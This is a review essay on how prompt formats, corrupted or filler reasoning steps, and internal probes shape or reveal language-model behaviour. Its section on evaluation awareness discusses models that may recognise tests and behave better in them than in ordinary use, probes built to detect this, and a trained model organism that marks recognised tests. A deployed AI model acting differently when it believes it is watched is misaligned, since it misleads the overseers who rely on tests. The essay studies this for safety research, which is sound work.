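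The final column is a rough measure of consistency. A model that guesses on a true-or-false statement is right about half the time, so the first column includes some questions solved by luck. Model size mattered more than training. The 32-billion-parameter version of GLM4 reached 28.9% on the consistency measure with no extra training, higher than any score the smaller version achieved.

Every question type in the main test also appeared in the varied training, so the test can't show transfer to new formats. The researchers also tested three of these types on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of reasoning tasks. Training on all four types raised accuracy there by 1.2 percentage points on open questions, 0.9 on multiple choice and 0.1 on true-or-false. What the model learned about answering these types of question therefore helped only a little with new material.

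### Training on many prompt templates

In a thesis that appeared online in October 2026, Sadrieh used a harder test. Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with tasks and templates that were absent from training. The templates came from a public collection of human-written prompts.

Training on several templates per dataset raised the average score on the new tasks by 1.4 to 4.1 points, compared with training on a single template. The score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the same order. Training on several templates also involved more updates, because each example appeared once per template. Sadrieh reports that longer training gave no benefit in early trials, but matching the number of updates would have shown whether the extra updates contributed to the gain.

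Higher averages did not reliably make answers to the same question more consistent. Sadrieh suspected that the templates were pushing the model in different directions during training. Each template implies a small increase or decrease in each parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates implied opposite changes for 57% of parameters. Averaging the changes partly cancelled them out, reducing their size by about a fifth.

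Sadrieh's remedy first discards the smallest changes. It then chooses the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes that agree with it. With invented numbers for one parameter:

```
Changes from three templates     +0.6    +0.2    −0.5
Ordinary average                 +0.1
Average after choosing "up"      +0.4
```

This roughly halved the variation between templates on individual questions in the two small models, which have 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The measure excluded questions that a model never got right, because a model that is always wrong can still be perfectly consistent. Llama 3.2 1B became more consistent but lost some accuracy, while the small Qwen model improved on both.

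The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. For these, Sadrieh trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and suspects that changes to adapters don't combine well in this way. The larger models were already much more consistent than the small ones, whatever the training method. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst template was 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B and 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

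### Merging adapters for different layouts

*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest of these experiments and the closest to formatting in the strict sense. The researchers trained one adapter per prompt layout for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, all on the task of counting the words in a sentence that contain a given letter. The layouts differed only in capitals, separators and spacing, following the grammar of Sclar and colleagues. The researchers then merged the adapters two at a time and tested the result on four new layouts.

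With one pair of layouts, the researchers' own merging method produced a model that did well on all four layouts. With another pair, a different method did best, and with a third pair every method failed. Training one adapter on a mixture of two layouts worked worse than training on either layout alone, but training on a mixture of three beat all the merged models. These results vary widely and come from one task, so it is hard to draw any general lesson except that training on two layouts does not reliably prepare a model for a third.

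### What reduced sensitivity reveals about its cause

If training data causes formatting sensitivity, training on varied formats should reduce it. A model trained on correct answers in every layout should gradually stop using layout to predict how good the answer will be.

But success would not show that such associations caused the sensitivity. A model might do badly with an unusual layout because it has trouble detecting where one field ends and the next begins. Training on varied layouts would help with that too, even if the model had never associated the layout with bad answers. All of these experiments also took place after pretraining, so they can't show which stage of training caused the sensitivity, but they do show that some of it can be changed without a new corpus.

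Results on unseen formats better distinguish the explanations. A model that has only learned to ignore a few familiar layouts should improve mostly on those, while one that has become better at identifying the parts of a prompt should also improve on new layouts. Sadrieh's average results on new tasks and templates suggest some general learning, but the templates' varied wording could also explain these results. The merged adapters transferred in some cases and failed in others. Su and colleagues trained a model on randomly varied separators, but its sensitivity to separators did not fall.

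A better experiment would train three copies of one base model on the same questions for the same number of updates. The first copy would see one layout and the second would see many, all with good answers. The third would see the same layouts as the second, but with careless answers in one of them. If the third copy did worse than the second only in that layout, that would show that an association between layout and answer quality can produce format sensitivity. Shaib and colleagues have already shown that training can create a similar dependence on sentence patterns. If the second copy did better than the first on layouts that neither had seen, it would have learned something more general about reading a prompt.

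## Experiments on the form and content of written reasoning

Models often solve more problems when they write out steps before answering, and some required formats hurt performance by cutting those steps short. The steps might help because they contain results that the model needs later. They might also help because text laid out in steps resembles the worked solutions in the training data, most of which end in a right answer. Or any extra text might help, because a model performs more computation with every token it processes.

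To separate these possibilities, researchers keep the form of the steps and corrupt their content, or keep the content and break the form. Suppose the question is how many pencils there are in 3 boxes of 12 with 5 loose ones:

```
Step layout, right sums        Step layout, wrong sums
Step 1: 3 × 12 = 36            Step 1: 3 × 12 = 52
Step 2: 36 + 5 = 41            Step 2: 52 + 5 = 19

No layout, right sums          No layout, wrong sums
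three twelves are 36 and       three twelves are 52 and
5 more make 41                 5 more make 19
```

If correct content helps the model, both versions with correct sums should improve its answers. If resemblance to good solutions helps, both versions with the step layout should. If the model only needs more tokens, all four versions should help about equally.

Some studies reorder the steps, which changes the structure of the reasoning rather than its layout. If step 2 comes before step 1, both lines are still there, but the 36 appears before its explanation.

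The timing of the corruption also matters. Putting wrong steps in the training data tests what a model can learn from flawed examples, while inserting them into a trained model's reply just before it answers tests whether the model uses what it has written. A model could learn well from flawed examples and still depend on its steps when it answers.

### Solved examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind on few-shot prompts in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six models 16 solved examples of a task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, this usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

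Examples without labels, or without texts, were about as useless as no examples. But random sentences paired with the permitted labels kept up to 95% of the benefit in MetaICL, a model trained specifically on few-shot prompts. Min and colleagues conclude that the format of the examples, meaning the pairing of a text with a label rather than the layout, matters a great deal.

The models could presumably recognize a positive review already, and the examples mainly showed them what kind of answer to give. This fits the idea that a prompt helps a model identify the type of document it is continuing. The content of the examples may still matter, because random labels in a two-label task are right about half the time. When every label was wrong, the model GPT-J lost almost 10% on classification.

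Models seem to tolerate flaws in written reasoning less well. Min and colleagues cite later work in which solved examples significantly hurt performance when their reasoning came from a different problem, though wrong equations hurt it less.

Models can also copy too much from a correct example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that received a worked problem about the digits 1 to 8 and then a different problem about the same digits. The model reused the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22. The copied step may have been correct, however, which weakens the example. If the number has to use each digit once, it can be divisible by 22 only if the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18.

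### Training on damaged reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, corrupted the reasoning that a model learned from. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by another model, damaging them in a different way each time. These are the average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
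| No extra training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final explanation | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

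The paper's subtitle states that structure, not content, is what matters. "Structure" here means the order of the steps and how they follow from one another. The experiments did not vary headings or bullets, so the result is weak evidence about formatting.

Content matters too, since accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. The model probably tolerated 70% random digits because the right digit was still the most common one. If 70% of digits are redrawn from 0 to 9, the original digit appears about 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time. A model that learns to predict the most likely token can average out that much noise, but when all digits are random there is nothing left to learn. The collapse might also come partly from random final answers. The paper specifies that the closing solutions stayed intact when the steps were shuffled, deleted or replaced, but not when the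 digits were changed.

Shuffling gives the clearest case of a model imitating the form of long reasoning without benefit. More than 92% of the replies from models trained on shuffled steps began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", though there was nothing yet to reconsider. These replies were longer than those of the model trained on correct solutions, but the model trained with all steps shuffled was no more accurate than before training.

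### Irrelevant steps in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a case where irrelevant steps helped. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned only from mazes and their correct paths. Others also learned to write a trace before the path, listing the cells that a standard search program had examined. In a "swapped" version of the training data, each maze came with its own path but another maze's trace.

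The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, which had already been through pretraining. All the models in this table trained on the same kind of maze:

| Model and training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with open chambers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
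| Qwen3 8B, paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The small models did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and far better than with none. A trace about another maze can't contain the path, so these models must have found the path through computation the text doesn't show.

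The trace may have helped by giving the model more tokens to compute with, or learning to write traces may have taught it something general about mazes. Putting the swapped trace after the path in training would distinguish between these explanations, because the model would learn from the same text but have no extra tokens before it answered.

The Qwen3 results seem to contradict the others, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. Swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces on the first two kinds of maze and 23 points worse in the caves. Correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points on mazes with long corridors and lowered it by 8 points in the caves, where they still did better than swapped traces. So the meaning of the steps did matter for the pretrained model, at least where there was room to improve.

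The small models did worse when the researchers swapped only some of the traces than when they swapped all or none. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of its meaning. Consistency might also explain why replacing steps did so much harm in Li and colleagues' experiment. Their replacement steps came from several problems at once, while each swapped maze trace was internally coherent.

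Even a model trained on correct traces can come to depend on them less. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one such model further, rewarding only correct paths. Its accuracy on the kind of maze it was originally trained on rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. But one illegal move makes a whole trace invalid, so an invalid trace may still have contained a lot of useful search.

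### Dots in place of steps

The most extreme version of the test replaces the content of the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots, which the model processes before it answers. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. When it writes a result such as "36", that result goes back in at the first layer, and the next step can build on it. A dot carries no result, but it adds a position where the layers can work on part of the problem. Dots should therefore help most with work that divides into independent parts.

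Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can benefit from producing dots in place of written reasoning. The task was to decide whether a list of two-digit entries contains three whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. The entries 10, 73 and 27 qualify because both sums are 10. A model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them.

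The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included written solutions made up of independent steps. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps used earlier results. Pfau and colleagues also cite tests from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks.

Some newer models benefit without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer, with five solved examples that also contained filler:

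| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Small systems of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
| Recalling a name and giving one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Adding two numbers recalled from memory | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |

The sequences all helped about equally, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, which is expected if the model uses filler positions to work on the question. Another large model, Qwen3 480B, gained only a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

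To check whether the model used what it computed at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied its activations there from one system of equations into its processing of another. This changed the answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave exactly the answer to the first system. The model had therefore stored something at the dots that affected its answer, even though the dots meant nothing to a reader.

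This is good evidence of computation that is not visible in the text, but it doesn't show that ordinary written steps play no part in the computation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working, each intermediate value became readable in its activations just before the model wrote it. With dots in place of the working, the values were spread across the dots, in a pattern closer to the one seen when the model answered immediately.

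### Changing the steps before the model answers

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested whether trained models depend on their written reasoning steps. They replaced the steps with random ones and measured how much accuracy fell. In a separate test, they kept the original steps and added a hint suggesting a wrong answer to the question. In the pattern they consider ideal, random steps lower accuracy significantly and the hint does not.

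Ordinary models showed this pattern in 30% of model-task combinations. Reasoning models, which also produce lengthy reasoning before writing their steps, showed it in 63%. Random steps lowered accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 4% on three-digit multiplication, but only from 95% to 93% on school word problems. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 99.6% to 28% on long addition and from 96% to 86% on harder mathematics.

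Replacing R1's private thinking made almost no difference, presumably because the written steps that followed still contained what it needed.

When neither the steps nor the hint affects a model's answer, Fu and colleagues compare the model to someone who has memorized the answers. That goes too far, because a model that ignores nonsense and still solves a word problem may not need to write anything down. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. It shows that the steps affected the answer, but random text might mislead a model that would have answered correctly without any steps.

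Fu and colleagues also compared ways of training or prompting a model. The effects in this table are average losses of accuracy over six tasks, as a share of the largest possible loss:

| What changed | Tasks with the ideal pattern | Effect of random steps | Effect of the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two solved examples in the prompt (GPT-3.5) | 2 → 3 | 40% → 50% | 16% → 9% |
| Training on demonstrations (Mistral 7B) | 3 → 0 | 40% → 32% | 37% → 39% |
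| Further training on preferences (Mistral 7B) | 0 → 1 | 32% → 30% | 39% → 20% |
| Rewards for answers a program can check (Qwen2.5 3B) | 1 → 4 | 61% → 59% | 8% → 6% |

Training a model to imitate a reasoning model's solutions raised accuracy but left the number of ideal tasks at three, the same as for an instruction-trained model built on the same base model. Fu and colleagues conclude that training with rewards for checkable answers strengthens the link between steps and answers the most.

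The averages don't support that conclusion. After training with such rewards, random steps had slightly less effect than before, so the number of ideal tasks increased because the hint influenced the model less. Some of the increase also comes from the significance threshold. On a test of reading and logic, the hint's effect fell from 3.1%, which counted as significant, to 1.9%, which did not.

Reasoning steps can influence an answer only if they come before it, which is why GPT-3.5 did so badly when it filled in the answer field of its JSON first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a similar problem with a template for writing out the situation, task, action and result. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer, to drive, in all 20 trials when the template was nearly the whole prompt.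 When the template was part of a 60-line prompt that also included an instruction to give specifics first, the model was right in no trials with one version of the prompt and in six with another.

One reply recommended walking and then worked through the template correctly, noting that the car has to be there. But in one of the long versions, none of the 20 replies mentioned this. The order of answer and reasoning is therefore only part of the explanation. The long prompts also differed from the short one in many other ways.

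### Writing a causal graph before answering

A more informative test replaces the written steps with equally sensible ones that lead to a different answer. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, did this in September 2026 with causal graphs. Their questions describe which variables are correlated and which are independent, and ask whether a causal claim must be true. A graph can summarize what follows, with an arrow where the direction of cause is certain and a plain line where it isn't. Assuming that there are no hidden causes:

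A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The graph is A → C ← B. "A causes C" must be true.

A and B correlate, and there is nothing else.
Graph:  A — B
"A causes B" may be false, because B might cause A.
```

In the new method, the model first writes the graph in a fixed format, then uses it in a second turn to judge the claim. Sun and colleagues compared this with a single turn in which the model received detailed instructions for the same analysis. They measured F1, which is high only if the model accepts most of the true claims and few false ones. Writing the graph raised Qwen3.5-27B's average over three runs from 77.5 to 86.5, with gains of 12.8, 4.0 and 10.2 points.

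The controls, each from a single run, help to explain the gain:

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, one turn | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| An extra turn of analysis in prose | 67.6 | not tested |
| Instructions about the graph, but no written graph | not tested | 74.5 |
| Written graph, format not enforced | 76.9 | not tested |
| Written graph, format enforced | 86.4 | 85.7 |

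Enforcing the format raised the score, unlike in many of the experiments on required formats. The main reason is that the model then produced a usable graph for 97% of the questions instead of 75%. Neither an extra turn nor extra instructions raised the score.

Sun and colleagues then changed the graph between the two turns for 192 questions. They changed only the form by listing the same connections in a different order, and only the content by substituting another valid graph for which the claim had the opposite truth value. Given only the graph and the claim, the model changed its answer in 1.0% of cases after the reordering and 90.1% after the substitution.

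That is strong evidence that the model can use a written structure and isn't just responding to its appearance. But it overstates how much the model relies on the graph in normal use, because the original description was hidden, leaving the model no other source. When the description was visible and contradicted the new graph, the answer followed the graph in only 28.1% of cases, compared with 3.1% that changed after reordering, so the model evidently uses both the description and the graph.

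The experiment doesn't show that a graph is better than prose with the same information, because the fixed format makes the model list every connection and the prose version may have left some out. A fairer control would require the prose to cover every pair of variables.

Graphs also did not help with every problem. On questions about family relationships, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 71% and 55% after writing an analysis in prose, but 18% and 22% after writing a graph. Even with correct graphs, accuracy reached only 34%, because the models had trouble combining the relationships in them.

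## Evidence from a model's internal activations

A model that gets a question wrong in one layout may have failed to work out the answer, or may have worked it out but failed to express it in the required form. The output alone doesn't show which happened, but researchers can look for evidence in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Sclar and colleagues found that they could identify a prompt's format from these activations almost perfectly. It is harder to establish what other information the activations contain and whether the model uses it.

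### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. To build one, researchers run a model on a set of labeled prompts and save the hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token. They then fit a weight for each number in it:

```
score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + ... + wn × hn + b
```

The sign of a probe's score determines which of two labels it assigns. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. It finds the probe weights that best separate the two groups of prompts, so if all the exam questions are multiple choice and all the other prompts are free text, the probe can classify every prompt correctly from layout alone.

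Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that perfect accuracy can be weak evidence of what a probe detects. They gave Qwen3 14B questions from three datasets, one each for deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning and inference to the best explanation. One probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and another identified the dataset equally well. When the researchers removed everything in the hidden states that a regression could predict from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to chance.

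The conclusion that the separation came entirely from format goes too far. Each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing information about the dataset also removed the label, and accuracy had to fall to chance whatever the probe had been using. Data of this kind can't show whether the probe relied on format or on the type of reasoning.

### Probes for whether a model recognizes a test

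Safety researchers want to find out whether models can detect tests, because a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use would look safer than it is. Earlier studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from user conversations. The probes also worked on other datasets and classified safety benchmarks as tests, which seemed to show that models can detect when they are being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) points out that benchmark questions also tend to have a rigid format that user requests lack.

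To separate the two, Devbunova assembled four sets of prompts that cross context with format:

| Format | From a test | From a user |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | Requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting. For example, it might turn a request for advice on houseplants into a question with four options and no mention of a test. The free-form requests matched the real benchmark questions in length.

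The usual kind of probe learns only from real benchmark questions and free-form requests, so format and context always go together in its training data. Devbunova compared it with a probe that learned from all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test, using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Prompts | Usual probe | Four-set probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
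| Test dialogues in free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications followed the format in every case. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formal language doesn't explain this. In an early version, the rewriting model sometimes filled in an answer, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Removing the answers raised this to 94% or 95%, so the earlier figures had understated the effect of format.

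### Context or dataset?

Devbunova concludes that the four-set probe learned the underlying difference between testing and ordinary use. But the probe was evaluated on a held-out fifth of the same four sets, where a prompt's source still predicts its label. All of the user prompts and none of the test prompts come from ShareGPT. In benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all of the user prompts and none of the test questions, so the probe might be able to distinguish them by writing style alone.

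The probe's perfect score on free-form test prompts is also suspicious. Each of these prompts contains only the opening line of a dialogue, without the question about the dialogue, and is shorter than the other prompts. They contain no obvious sign of a test, so the probe more likely detected which dataset they came from.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts to measure how much a probe can gain from recognizing datasets. Fomin measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The score fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the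 time.

The same method could show what the four-set probe learned. Researchers would test the probe on a new benchmark and a new collection of user requests, using one model to rewrite the prompts from both sources into both formats. If the probe still made few errors, it would have learned something general about tests; otherwise, it had probably learned to recognize the original datasets. A stricter version would keep the request the same and change only the earlier text that shows whether it is part of a test.

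Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, and neither classified any of them as a test. The four-set probe may not generalize, but the model may also not have represented these prompts as tests, because they are harmful requests that a real user might send.

### The follow-up on open models

In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues asked open models directly whether prompts from the same four sets came from a test (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*). The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the four sets. It correctly classified over 90% of the real benchmark questions but almost none of the user requests in benchmark format.

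A model's activations may contain information that its answers don't express, so these results don't refute the four-set probe's results. A more relevant test in the same study trained probes on separate pairs of prompts and then applied them to the four sets. For ten Gemma models, the best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, and the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the first range. The comparison isn't exact because the models and training prompts differ from Devbunova's, but such modest scores make it more likely that the four-set probe relied on recognizing datasets.

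Nayan and colleagues also argue that the internal signal persists when prompts are rewritten. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at saying whether it was in a test fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8% on rewritten prompts, while a probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. But the rewrites in that comparison kept each original question and added the same text to all of them, such as an instruction to answer in JSON, so whatever cue the probe had learned to use was still present.

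Matched training prompts avoid some of these problems. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the probe separated real user requests from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer, though it did worse than chance in some layers. The signal was already present in two Olmo models before post-training and became stronger after training on demonstrations. But the test prompts came from different datasets, so the signal may partly reflect their format.

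Most of these tests also assume that a model recognizes every benchmark question as part of a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognized a test. When the prompt didn't say whether it was a test, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU but 2.8% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. MMLU's multiple-choice layout alone doesn't explain the difference, since the model added the sign to 18.9% of its answers on a multiple-choice safety test.

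None of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign is a trained behavior and may not match what the original model recognized. Even so, labeling every IFEval prompt as a recognized test would probably mislabel most of them.

### How an answer format can hide knowledge

A model might also work out the right answer but fail to give it in the required format. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested for this with 80 questions about cause and effect in stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe recovered the answer that the story supported at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

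They then kept the stories and changed the answer format. Qwen2.5 7B was right 26.3% of the time when it had to say whether one thing caused the other, and 98.8% when it chose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. Its accuracy on two intermediate formats was 58.8% and 71.3%.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the story favors the right answer, but the word "yes" also has to overcome a habit of saying "no". With invented numbers for the scores that determine the next token:

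```
                                 Yes or no    Two arrows
Support from the story              +2            +2
Effect of the habit                 −3             0
Right answer's lead                 −1            +2
Probability of right answer         27%           88%
```

The model has the same information from the story in both columns. A probe can separate that information from the habit, but the model's answer depends on both. Qwen's errors are consistent with this, because they were often confident. On 41% of the questions, it gave more than 97% of the probability to one of the two words, usually "no".

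The comparison between formats has weaknesses. The correct answer was always "yes", so the 26.3% is how often the model said yes. The correct arrow was always option A, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. But a fixed preference for A can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen was correct less than 40% of the time when option A was "Yes" and option B was "No".

The arrow question may also be easier because it takes for granted that one thing causes the other, so the model only has to choose the direction. Even if smoking prevents lung cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, as common sense would suggest. The model could still tell the directions apart when Ding and Zhang replaced the names with placeholders, which counts against this explanation. But the placeholders were the letters C and E, which might suggest "cause" and "effect".

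The probe's high accuracy calls for similar caution because its labels partly overlap with the form of the question, as the researchers acknowledge. A probe trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 67.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The researchers also wrote more carefully controlled questions, on which a probe for Qwen2.5 14B was always right. But the model's yes-or-no answers were always right too, so these questions provide no example of hidden knowledge.

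The format effect is large. It also appeared in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 31.2% with yes-or-no answers and 100% with arrows, so assistant training can't be the only cause. A better test would put the correct arrow second in half of the questions, include questions whose correct answer is "no", and offer "neither" as an option.

### What changing activations adds

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They may erase a direction in the hidden state, push the state along that direction (called steering), or copy in activations from another prompt. Almost any large change can disturb a model, so they also need to make random changes of the same size for comparison.

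Sahoo and colleagues used random directions as a control. Steering along the directions that separated the types of reasoning they studied gave 40.0% on their accuracy measure, against 31.7% for random directions. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the model used those directions to choose a way of reasoning.

Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction in its activations at three layers. Its score for telling tests from ordinary conversations fell from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random change made almost no difference. This shows that the model's judgment depended on something along that direction, but not what the direction represents. Changing how strongly a prompt resembled a benchmark could have the same effect. In a small Gemma model, most of the internal features with the largest differences between test and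 user prompts seemed to correspond to formatting.

The layer where researchers intervene also matters. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered incorrectly and replaced the hidden state for each with one from a similar question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers, compared with 13 when the hidden state came from a random question. But they made the replacement at the last token in the last layer, after which the model only converts the hidden state into token probabilities, so copying the state copies the other question's answer. In the 24 successes, that answer was right for both questions. Copying a state from an earlier layer would be more informative, because the model would still have to use it to compute an answer.

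### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) both read and changed activations to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and some source code. The model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit, but the prompt doesn't state the width, and tokens don't come with a count of their characters.

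In one of their examples, the earlier lines are up to 50 characters wide and the likely next word is "aluminum":

```
Line width                               50
Characters already in this line          42
Characters remaining                      8
Space needed for " aluminum."            10

10 is more than 8, so the model breaks the line.
```

The model computes line lengths in stages. In the first layers, several attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and adjust for longer or shorter tokens. Similar heads measure the width of earlier lines.

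The model represents each character count as a position on a curve in six dimensions, which lets it distinguish 150 counts without using very large numbers. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width just before the line is full. Each head is most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give a good estimate of the space remaining. Near the end of the computation, the model compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

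A simple probe could predict the character count very accurately from an early layer, but it didn't reveal the curve along which the model represents the count. Gurnee and colleagues report that they made little progress with probes and activation copying until they had identified the internal features involved. A probe can predict a quantity accurately without showing how the model represents it.

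To test the mechanism, the researchers erased the six dimensions that held the character count. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Changing the model's estimate of the remaining space had a similar effect. These tests are stronger than ordinary steering because the proposed mechanism predicts which count should produce a line break.

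The model must have learned to predict line breaks from text, its only source of information about where people put them. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting the breaks well at every width. A memorized link between certain words and line breaks couldn't explain this, so the model was calculating with quantities that aren't stated in the prompt. The mechanism may differ in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the setup with open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

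Learned associations still affect the calculation. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption were mostly marks used in code or as separators. The model had learned from code where a count might need to start, and it applied that rule in prose, where the marks had no such meaning.
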